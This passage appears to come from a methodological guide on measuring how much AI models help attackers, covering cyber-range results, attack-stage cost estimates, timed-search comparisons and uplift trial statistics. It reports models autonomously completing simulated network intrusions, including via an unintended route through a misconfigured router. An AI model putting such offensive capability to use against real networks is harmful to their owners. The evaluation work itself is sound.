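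Evaluators should choose a harmless substitute based on which steps it shares with the harmful procedure. If a substitute covers three steps of a five-step procedure and each of those steps works 90 per cent of the time, the chance of completing the whole procedure could be anything from zero to 73 per cent, depending on the other two steps. More runs of the substitute wouldn't narrow that range. Experts have to estimate how often the untested steps would work, and the evaluator should report those estimates separately from the laboratory results.

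A model's failure on a substitute task is also hard to interpret. If a model can't write a working protocol for a harmless, well-documented procedure, it will probably do worse on a similar but less documented one. But the substitute may contain a difficult step that the harmful procedure doesn't need. Outside researchers often can't check how well the two match because, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks is confidential.

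## Testing cybersecurity answers by running them

Experts can safely test attack code by running it on a computer set up for the purpose, whereas they can't carry out a dangerous biological procedure to see whether it works. A school computing class, for example, might practise on a deliberately vulnerable web server with no connection to the internet. The teacher hides a random string of letters, called a flag, in a file that visitors shouldn't be able to read. Anyone who produces the string has almost certainly read the file. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes capture-the-flag challenges like this as the most common test of models' offensive skills.

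A short program can compare the string with the right one, so correctness is easier to check than in chemistry or biology. An answer gets full marks if it works, even if no expert foresaw the method, and none if it doesn't, however fluent it is.

The automatic check can still mislead. The solution may have been in a model's training data, so Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 50 challenges that were not public. Failures are harder to interpret because they may come from the limits of the test. The study allowed 30 commands per challenge, so a model that needed 40 would have failed.

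### From a claim to a simulated network

A model's claim that a program contains a flaw is the weakest evidence. Someone has to check the claim before it proves anything, because a confident description of a flaw that doesn't exist can read just like a correct one.

A reproducible fault is better evidence. The model supplies an input that makes the program crash or give a wrong result, and the evaluator gets the same fault several times on fresh copies. This proves that the program has a defect, at least in that version and with those settings, but the defect may not be a security problem, because many crashes only stop the program.

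In a working demonstration, the model uses the flaw to do something the owner meant to prevent, such as reading the teacher's file. This proves that someone could exploit the flaw on that machine, but another machine may run a different version or have protections that the training machine lacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 tasks that each test a single skill, at four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

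A multi-step exercise takes place on a cyber range, a simulated network of several computers. The model must choose its own steps from a starting point to a goal. Success shows that it can follow a plan over many steps and recover from mistakes on that network.

Failure on a range proves much less than success does. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested models on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 computers. They counted a network as solved if the system obtained at least one critical computer or piece of data. The best earlier system, which used Claude Sonnet 4, solved three networks. The same model solved 37 when the researchers let it choose broad tasks and had specialised programs carry them out. An evaluator who had tried only the earlier system would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do this kind of work.

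### Counting false positives

When a model reports flaws, evaluators should count the false reports as well as the real ones. Suppose a practice program contains ten planted flaws and a model makes 20 reports, of which eight describe planted flaws and 12 describe nothing real. Its recall, the share of the flaws it found, is 80 per cent (8 / 10). Its precision, the share of its reports that were right, is 40 per cent (8 / 20). If each false report takes half an hour to rule out, the 12 false reports waste six hours.

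A report that matches no planted flaw isn't necessarily false, because the program may contain a flaw that the teacher didn't know about. Evaluators should try to reproduce the reported flaw before they count the report as an error. They can also give the model a copy of the program with the planted flaws repaired. If the model still reports one of those flaws, that report is wrong.

Practice programs tend to make precision look too good because they contain so many flaws. A model might catch 80 per cent of flawed functions (small units of code) and wrongly flag 2 per cent of sound ones. In a program with 100 flawed functions out of 1,000, it makes 80 correct reports and 18 false ones, so its precision is 82 per cent. If only ten of the 1,000 are flawed, the same model makes eight correct reports and about 20 false ones, and its precision falls to 29 per cent.

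False positives matter less if the model can run code, because it can test its claims and drop those that fail. A precision score based only on written reports may therefore understate what the model could do with a practice machine. On somebody else's live system, though, each failed test could alert the owner.

### AISI's 32-step exercise and its successors

AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

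In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. That version also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure wasn't evidence that it couldn't attack the industrial part.

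Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. The April version finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for its true success rate. If the true rate were about 7 per cent, it would finish three or more attempts out of ten only 2.5 per cent of the time. If the rate were about 65 per cent, it would finish three or fewer equally rarely. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would be about 21 to 40 per cent.

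The improvement from three successes to six is also uncertain. If both versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 37 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, although that result also comes from only ten attempts.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved a much harder range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and AISI didn't deliberately plant a route to the goal. An infrastructure problem cut one run short, and Mathur gives the total number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved the range.

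| Range | Model | Runs finished successfully | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
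| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The automatic check correctly recorded that the models had reached the goal, but it could not show that they had skipped part of the exercise. People have to read the logs to find that out. AISI plans to test future models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

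### What a simulated network leaves out

On The Last Ones, nobody defended the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

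Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watched the alerts or responded to them. According to Help Net Security, the designers had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems, unlike most companies' networks. A model that does well there may struggle with unfamiliar software on a real company's network, but old systems could also make that network easier to attack.

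The consequences of failure are the hardest part of a real attack to reproduce. When a run on a range fails, the evaluator loses some computing time and can try again. A real attacker may not get another attempt, because a failed attack may alert the victim, who can then close the way in, and may lead the police to the attacker.

Evaluators can narrow this gap by recording every action that would have raised an alert and reporting both the success rate for all runs and a second rate that counts a run as failed if a competent security team would have stopped it. The second rate depends on an expert's view of how quickly that team would react, so it brings back some of the judgement that the automatic check removed. A trained team defending the range would be a better test, but it would cost more and its results would vary from day to day.

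AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) draw different but reasonable lessons from the December result. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings about the models' ability "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could all improve the results. Peter Haigh of the NCSC was talking about real attacks when he warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

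Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. So the result is still relevant despite the missing defenders, though more so to a company that has no security team than to a bank that has one working around the clock.

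AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which the public can't do. The protection these safeguards give may not last, because Haigh expects open-weight models to reach similar ability in 2027.

### Finding the costly stages of an attack

A high score on a range doesn't show which part of an attack the model makes easier, or whether that part was limiting attackers. To find this out, Rodriguez and colleagues propose collecting typical attacks, dividing each into stages, identifying the stages that take attackers the most resources, and testing whether a model reduces the resources those stages require. To choose the attacks, they drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

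Ten security experts at Google studied 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. They estimated how many days of work and how much money each stage would take if a Google expert of average skill repeated the attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 per cent of the attack's total cost.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
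|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the tools from outside | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for | 5 | 17.6% |

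Given these averages, a model that halved the cost of weaponisation would cut the cost of the whole attack by about 18 per cent. A model that eliminated the cost of installation would cut the total by only 3 per cent, even if it did very well in a test of that stage.

The estimates are rough. Each expert assessed two attacks, and six of the 13 attacks were estimated by only one expert, whose work a colleague then reviewed. One attack can also change an average a lot. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, the share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6 to 11 per cent.

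How much effort a stage takes an expert doesn't show whether a beginner can do it. Installation might take a professional a day, but someone who has never done it might fail. Evaluators should therefore ask which stages novices can't do at all, as well as which take a lot of effort, because the chance of finishing depends on every stage.

The researchers then gave the 50 challenges to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. It solved 11, including four of the eight easy challenges and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40 per cent on tasks about avoiding detection but only 6 per cent on tasks about exploiting flaws. It often made small mistakes in its commands or kept trying slight variations of a method that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and attack more targets, without giving them new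 abilities.

This conclusion is now out of date. On Zero Energy, the Astra models ran their own experiments and built or repaired tools as they went, according to Help Net Security. Building tools resembles weaponisation, the stage that the Google experts found most expensive, so newer models may save attackers money there.

The framework remains useful, but applying it takes more than a success rate, which doesn't show how many hours the model saved. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest also measuring how long the model takes compared with people using ordinary tools, how much expertise its user needs, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets.

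### What a run costs

Published costs per run are low. Singer and colleagues report that successful attacks on their emulated networks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The median is a better guide than the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

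The average cost of a success includes the money spent on failed runs. If every run costs $100 and 30 per cent succeed, each success costs about $333 on average. After 3 successes in 10 runs, however, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, so the average cost could be anywhere from about $150 to $1,500.

An evaluator also needs to know what a person would charge for the same work. The 20 hours of expert work on The Last Ones would cost about $5,000 at the salary Rodriguez and colleagues assumed and a working year of 2,000 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder Zero Energy cost about a thirtieth of that. The comparison is approximate because the networks differ and the model had some accidental help. The price of a run also leaves out setup work, and an attacker would first have to find a model that doesn't refuse and get into the target network.

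Estimates of how long human experts need are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved one of the tasks in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI thought a human expert could need about 12 hours. The model was roughly 70 times as fast as that estimate, but one task is not enough to estimate how much time models usually save.

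### Studies of people using models

There is much less evidence on how much models help people attack computers than on what models do alone. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure help to a human attacker on Zero Energy. The two studies below involved people, but neither gives a good estimate of how much a model would help someone carry out an attack.

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one computer science student for almost a year. The student, who was also one of the two researchers, had never entered a capture-the-flag competition. She used software that connects language models to security tools, practised on challenges from one competition, and then attempted five from Austria's national cybersecurity challenge. The researchers compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had attempted the national challenge.

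They report that the software helped the student get started by giving her an overview and a structure to follow. It also let her try many strategies without spending much time on each. This is useful evidence about how a beginner might work with such a tool, but it comes partly from her own reflections.

The comparison can't measure uplift. Nobody knows how the student would have done without the software, and she had about six years of experience running computer systems. The survey respondents reported their own solving times. Most of them used AI in some part of their work, so they weren't a no-AI comparison group. Schachner and Wachter sensibly chose not to run significance tests on a single person.

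*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) had more participants but tested defensive tasks. In one task, 34 people judged whether emails were phishing (fraudulent messages), first alone and then with a chatbot, or the other way round. In the other, 24 people with a background in computer science searched network traffic records for signs of a break-in.

The chatbot helped people raise fewer false alarms about genuine emails (higher precision) and miss fewer break-ins in the network records (higher recall). People also tended to accept a confident answer whether or not it was right.

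Each person judged only three emails or two network records in each condition. Everyone did the network task alone first, so practice may explain part of that improvement. The models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are also several generations old. Getting better at recognising a break-in with a chatbot's help does not show that a person could carry one out.

Tests of models working alone don't measure how much a model helps a person, because a person may get more or less out of a model than it achieves by itself. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same practice network to novices with and without the model.

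## Estimating the knowledge, time and cost one answer saves

Evaluators can't run a trial for every worrying answer, but they can estimate what one answer adds by asking someone without access to the model to look for the same content elsewhere. An expert then compares what that person found, and how long the search took, with what the model provided.

### The timed search

Suppose a pupil's plate is empty after the plasmid exercise, and a model suggests a cause and a fix. The evaluator gives the same question to a second pupil with similar training, who has three hours to answer it using only the baseline resources chosen beforehand. The second pupil should not see the model's answer, because an answer that names the likely fault also supplies search terms, which would make the search look far easier than it would be without the model.

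The searcher notes each useful piece of information, where and when they found it, and which fix they would try. The expert then marks both answers with the same rubric, without knowing which came from the model. If the searcher finds nothing that works, the expert should record the time as "more than three hours". Recording it as three hours would understate what the model saved, because the searcher might have needed ten hours or never succeeded.

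One searcher may be unusually quick or lucky, so evaluators need several for each question. *A Search Engine for Discovery of Scientific Challenges and Directions* (2021) describes a harmless study with a similar design. Ten people, most with a scientific background, compared a new search tool with PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each person had 20 queries and up to three minutes per query to list as many open research problems or new directions as they could. Ten of the queries were the same for everyone, which let the researchers compare results directly. Participants found substantially more with the new tool. Three minutes may be enough to make a list, but finding out why an experiment failed takes longer, and too short a limit would make almost any model look valuable.

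### What the model contributed

The searcher's notes also help the expert work out why the search fell short and what the model did that the searcher couldn't.

| Contribution | What the model does for the pupil | What the searcher ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Picks a method that suits the cells in the kit | Six methods and no reason to prefer one |
| Synthesis | Combines the supplier's leaflet with advice from a forum | Both sources, but no connection between them |
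| Translation of jargon | Explains that "competent" cells are cells prepared to take up DNA | The right page, closed after a minute |
| Adaptation | Changes the warming step to suit a pan of water | A correct method that needs a heating block |
| Repair | Works out from the pupil's description that the cells died | Ten possible causes and no way to choose |

A biology graduate would gain nothing from the explanation of "competent" but might still need help with the repair. A model can also be good at one kind of help and bad at another. In at least one field of Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues found that the effects for writing a plan from scratch and for improving an existing one were statistically significant and in opposite directions.

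### When everything in the answer is public

Even if every fact in an answer is already on the web, a model provides a form of uplift if it finds or combines those facts far faster than a person with a search engine could, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*. They think a model that simply repeats public information is unlikely to change what attackers can do. MITRE (2024), an American non-profit that does research for the government, similarly judged that in certain circumstances chatbots helped with research and development about as much as ordinary web searches.

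Information helps a person only if they can find it, recognise that it answers their question and apply it. Suppose the fix for the empty plate is on a public web page. Half of pupils find the page in an afternoon, 60 per cent of those recognise it as the answer, and half of those carry it out correctly, so 15 per cent of pupils succeed (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). If a model gave every pupil the same fix, 80 per cent recognised that it was right and half of those carried it out correctly, 40 per cent would succeed (1 × 0.8 × 0.5), even though the fix was already public.

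A reporter for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting the shapes of proteins. The reporter found the protein but could make little sense of the codes and scores on the page. A chatbot could explain the terms, the reporter writes, but gathering enough information to use the result would still take an exhausting amount of effort. In this case, the chatbot would have helped much more with understanding the result than with using it.

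The pilot of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark suggests where a model helps. Ackerman and colleagues had noted why ordinary search fell short on each question. When the information was probably public but slow to gather, 43 per cent of the model's answers scored at least 6 out of 10 for completeness, compared with 34 per cent when it might not have been on the web at all. Accuracy was similar for both kinds of question. These results are what one would expect if the model was mainly gathering public information, but the pilot covered only one model.

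For some answers, it is right to object that the model adds little because the information is already public. If most searchers find a working fix in five minutes, the model has saved them five minutes at most. A timed search can show whether this is true of a particular answer, which a general argument about public information can't do.

### When the quicker answer is wrong

A fast answer can also slow the user down. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars according to how much cargo space each had for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. People using the GPT-3.5 tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, while those using the search engine took 3.4.

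On four routine choices, the two groups were about equally accurate. The fifth choice involved a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong. There, 47 per cent of the people using the model chose correctly, compared with 93 per cent of those using the search engine. Nobody who got the wrong figure asked about it again, and the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

The wording of the question also mattered. Thirty people asked the model only one question about the last pair of cars, and 23 got a wrong answer. Most of the 23 had pasted in the task's instructions, while the seven who got a right answer had reworded them. An expert who tests one carefully written prompt may therefore overestimate how good an answer ordinary users would get.

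In a second experiment, the researchers marked figures in red when the model had assigned them a low probability. People checked more when they had a reason to doubt a figure, and their accuracy on the hard choice was 53 per cent with the red marks and 26 per cent without them.

These models are old, they couldn't hold a conversation, and the researchers picked the fifth pair of cars because the model got it wrong. The 47 per cent therefore doesn't estimate how often people using current models go wrong. But people may still fail to check a plausible answer. In the biothreat pilot, specialists rated how likely a user was to accept an answer instead of trying again or looking elsewhere, and the average was 81 out of 100. The same answers averaged below 5 out of 10 for completeness, so many users might have stopped looking before they had everything they needed.

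Participants in the car study lost nothing by choosing the wrong car, but a pupil who tries the wrong fix loses a night waiting for the next plate to grow. Evaluators should therefore measure how long it takes to find a fix that works, not how long it takes to get an answer.

### Four measures

Gupta and colleagues describe uplift as a possible reduction in the time, skill, judgement or tacit knowledge that a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a plan. Evaluators can use four measures to put numbers on such savings:

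- The training level needed is the lowest level at which an agreed share of people, such as half, get a correct result.
- Hours to a correct result run from the first question until a fix works, including failed attempts.
- The number of attempts is how many fixes the person tests, up to and including the one that works.
- Money spent covers materials, equipment, paid help and access to the model, for all the attempts together.

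To measure how much training an answer replaces, evaluators can repeat the timed search with people of different backgrounds. If undergraduates can find a working fix with a search engine but school pupils can find one only with the model, the model has replaced some university training for that one problem.

Luca Righetti's GovAI report on bioterrorism makes a similar comparison for a far harder task. It estimates what share of people could make a virus in a laboratory with and without a hypothetical AI coach. With the coach, the share rises from about 20 to 40 per cent for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, from 1 to 11 per cent for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and from 0.1 to 1 per cent for everyone else.

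On these figures, a person without a science degree who has the coach is as likely to succeed as a science graduate without it. A measure of hours saved would not show this. But the figures are one author's judgement, and the rise of ten percentage points for graduates is part of his definition of the coach rather than a finding.

Money matters most when the user has a fixed budget. Gupta and colleagues gave the imaginary attacker $7,500 in three of their four scenarios. With that budget, saving $2,000 makes little difference to a $5,000 plan, which the attacker could already afford, but it makes a $9,000 plan affordable. Evaluators can convert hours into dollars, as the Google experts did for the stages of a cyberattack, but a person with plenty of time and no money can't turn those hours into cash.

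None of the four measures covers a person's willingness to attempt an attack. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues point out that access to a model may make an attacker more confident of success, and so more likely to try, even if the model saves no time.

### Repairing the plasmid exercise

Suppose the pupil with the empty plate could look for a fix in two ways. A web search takes 3 hours and produces a fix that works 40 per cent of the time. The model takes 10 minutes and produces one that works 70 per cent of the time. Either way, preparing a new plate and seeing whether colonies grow takes 16 hours.

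A fix that works 40 per cent of the time takes 2.5 attempts on average (1 / 0.4). The expected time to success is the length of one attempt divided by the chance that it works:

Search: (3 + 16) / 0.4 = 47.5 hours

Model: (1/6 + 16) / 0.7 ≈ 23.1 hours

The model's answer arrives 18 times faster, but the expected time to success falls by only about half because lab work takes up most of each attempt.

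| | Search | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get an answer | 3 hours | 10 minutes |
| Chance that the fix works | 40% | 70% |
| Expected number of attempts | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Expected time to success | 47.5 hours | 23.1 hours |
| Expected cost, at $10 of materials per attempt | $25 | $14 |
| Chance of success with money for two attempts | 64% | 91% |

Most of the time saved comes from the model's accuracy. If the model kept its speed but was right only 40 per cent of the time, the expected time would be 40.4 hours, a saving of about 7 hours. If it took 3 hours but was right 70 per cent of the time, the expected time would be 27.1 hours, a saving of about 20 hours.

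The model would slow the pupil down if its fixes worked less than 34 per cent of the time, even though every answer still arrived in ten minutes. It would also slow the pupil down at the success rates from the hard choice in the car study, where search was right 93 per cent of the time and the model 47 per cent. At those rates, the pupil would need 20.4 hours on average with search and 34.4 hours with the model.

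The speed of the answer matters more when testing is quick, so the same ten-minute answer can save a much larger share of the time in computing than in biology. If the pupil were repairing a computer program and could test each fix in five minutes, the expected time would fall from 7.7 hours to 21 minutes, a factor of about 22.

### If attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so each new fix the pupil tries after a failure has the same chance of working, whatever has failed before. In practice, the pupil may learn from a failure, which would raise the chance next time, or the model may keep suggesting versions of the same wrong fix.

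In the worst case, the model is right at once for 70 per cent of pupils and never right for the others. If pupils kept asking it, 30 per cent would never succeed, and an average time to success would be meaningless. If they instead switched to searching after one failure, and searching still worked as well as before, their expected time would be 30.4 hours (16.2 + 0.3 × 47.5). That is 17 hours less than searching from the start, but the saving depends on pupils knowing when to stop trusting the model.

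### How sure the expert can be

For dangerous content, the expert often has to estimate the success rates because nobody can test the fixes. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts give a best guess and an interval for each quantity, using a four-step procedure meant to reduce overconfidence. The interval expresses how unsure the expert is about the quantity, not how much the quantity varies from case to case.

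When both success rates are uncertain, the estimate of time saved can vary widely. Suppose the expert thinks the model's fixes work between 50 and 85 per cent of the time, and the searcher's between 25 and 55 per cent. The model could then save as little as 2 hours or as much as 57. Both extremes are unlikely, since each requires the two rates to lie at opposite ends of their ranges, but an expert who reported only the best guess of 24 hours would hide this uncertainty. A few more timed searches would narrow the searcher's range if the fixes were safe to test.

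An estimate based on one answer also leaves out the benefit of follow-up questions. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* gives this as one reason for testing with human participants. A pupil who told the model that its first fix had failed might get a better one. To measure this benefit, the evaluator would have to run a small trial in which some people use the model, others use only a search engine, and everyone works on the problem until they solve it or run out of time.

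## Designing a trial with and without the model

In an uplift trial, the assisted group gets the model and the comparison group gets only the baseline. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so talent, schooling and determination should be spread about evenly between them. They then compare how many people in each group succeed. If the assisted group does much better, the model is the most likely reason.

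Medicine has tested drugs this way for decades, but chatbots are harder to test. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a revision of their RAND working paper, Paskov, Wei and colleagues point out that such trials assume a fixed treatment and a clear alternative to it. But models change every few months, and AI tools are already part of ordinary work. The paper's interviews date from mid-2025, and only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company, so it says little about how companies run their own trials.

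### From the question to the analysis plan

Evaluators who want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners with the plasmid exercise can define the question by writing the result first, with blanks for the numbers. Based on a template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the result might read: "Among adults with no laboratory experience, two weeks' access to the chatbot changed the share who grew the right colonies by __ percentage points (95% interval __ to __), compared with web search alone."

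The participants should resemble the attackers the trial is concerned with. Nobody can recruit real attackers, so evaluators use students or professionals, whose motives are different. Practical demands narrow the choice further. Hong and colleagues needed people who were free for half of every working day for eight weeks, and four in five of those they enrolled were undergraduates. Gupta and colleagues had to invite more than 7,000 people to find their 527 participants.

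Evaluators next assign participants to groups at random. In a small trial, most of the experienced chatbot users could still end up in one group by chance. Evaluators can prevent this by sorting people by experience, then assigning them at random within each level. Whoever enrols participants shouldn't know which group the next person will join, because they might steer someone promising towards the group with the model. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician make the assignments using a public source of random numbers.

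If students share a laboratory, those with the chatbot will pass on its advice to those without it, so evaluators may have to assign whole classes rather than individual students. Classmates tend to get similar results, so evaluators learn less from a class of 20 than from 20 unconnected people. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between classes. With classes of 20 and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs 1.95 times as many people as one that assigns students individually.

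The task should state a goal and leave the method to the participants, because the model might help them find one. Hong and colleagues gave people no protocols and made them pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Any task covers only some of the routes to a goal, and an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

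Both groups should have the same equipment, instructions and screen layout, so that the model is the only difference. Evaluators should also train everyone to use chatbots before assigning them to groups, as Hong and colleagues did in a four-hour course. If people learn their group first, those without the model may not pay attention during the training, or may quit.

The evaluators then set a time limit and choose one primary outcome, such as whether the right colonies are on the plate by the last day. Hong and colleagues kept the grading in their trial blind by having participants work under pseudonyms and having two couriers, who did no grading, collect the samples and shuffle those from both groups together.

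Before collecting data, evaluators should publicly register the primary outcome, the statistical test, the rule for deciding what counts as material uplift and the reasons for excluding participants. They may still have to change the plan. Hong and colleagues cut the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original level after the study ended, because participants had received too little material to reach it. They made the change while the analysts were still blind to who had used a model.

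The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who drop out or never open the chatbot. Otherwise, the groups may no longer be comparable. For example, if the model keeps weaker students from giving up, an analysis of only those who stayed would compare an assisted group of mixed ability with an unusually able unassisted group. On one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, the assisted group's lead was statistically significant only when the analysis excluded people who had missed too many sessions.

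### Two ways to compare success rates

If p₁ is the success rate of the assisted group and p₀ that of the comparison group, evaluators can compare them in two ways:

Difference in success rates = p₁ − p₀

Risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

Suppose 1 per cent of beginners complete the exercise with a search engine and 4 per cent with the model. The risk ratio is 4, and the difference is three percentage points, or 30 more successes per 1,000 beginners. If the rates were 50 and 65 per cent, the ratio would be only 1.3, but the model would add 150 successes per 1,000.

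A large ratio can also come from very few successes. With 100 people in each group, rates of 1 and 4 per cent mean that one person succeeded without the model and four succeeded with it. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 35, and one more success in the group without the model would cut the ratio from 4 to 2. Evaluators also cannot apply a ratio from a hard task to an easy one. If half the people succeed at the easy task without the model, a ratio of 4 would imply a success rate of 200 per cent with it.

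A small difference can still matter if each success could kill thousands of people. A difference of three percentage points would mean three more successful attackers for every 100 who tried. Evaluators should therefore report both measures with their intervals, and the rule for material uplift should specify which one applies.

### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Evaluators commonly aim for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level of significance, which means that if the model made no difference, the trial would wrongly report one 5 per cent of the time. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

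n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a rise from 6 to 12 per cent:

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036 ≈ 353

| Comparison group | Assisted group | Difference | Risk ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.0 | 421 |
| 6% | 12% | 6 points | 2.0 | 353 |
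| 50% | 65% | 15 points | 1.3 | 167 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1.5 | 55 |

Few trials are this large. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, can detect a rise in the success rate from 50 to 75 per cent, or from 6 to about 25 per cent, but would usually miss a doubling from 6 to 12 per cent.

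Evaluators also have to guess the success rates in advance, and a bad guess can leave a trial too small to detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group because they expected 18.8 per cent of the comparison group and 40.4 per cent of the assisted group to finish the core tasks. Forecasters in a companion study predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were between 5 and 7 per cent. At that level, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from about 6.6 to 12.4 per cent.

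A larger pilot would have helped. Evaluators can also register a plan to check the two groups' combined success rate partway through and recruit more people if it is too low. Since they would see only the combined rate, they would not learn whether the model was helping.

The right significance level is open to dispute. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5 per cent for new claims, because the field is young and false findings could set bad precedents. Detecting a rise from 6 to 12 per cent would then take about 600 people per group instead of 353. With only 353, the chance of detecting a real doubling would fall from 80 to 50 per cent.

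That is a serious drawback in a test of dangerous help. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, which favours using the looser significance level and repeating the trial to catch false alarms. Hong and colleagues were more lenient still and tested only whether the model helped. Such a one-sided test needs about 278 people per group in the same example, but it can't establish that a model makes people perform worse.

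### The temptation of easier outcomes

Few beginners finish a long procedure, so evaluators may be tempted to measure an early step that about half of them complete. In the table, detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent takes fewer than half as many people as detecting a rise from 6 to 12 per cent.

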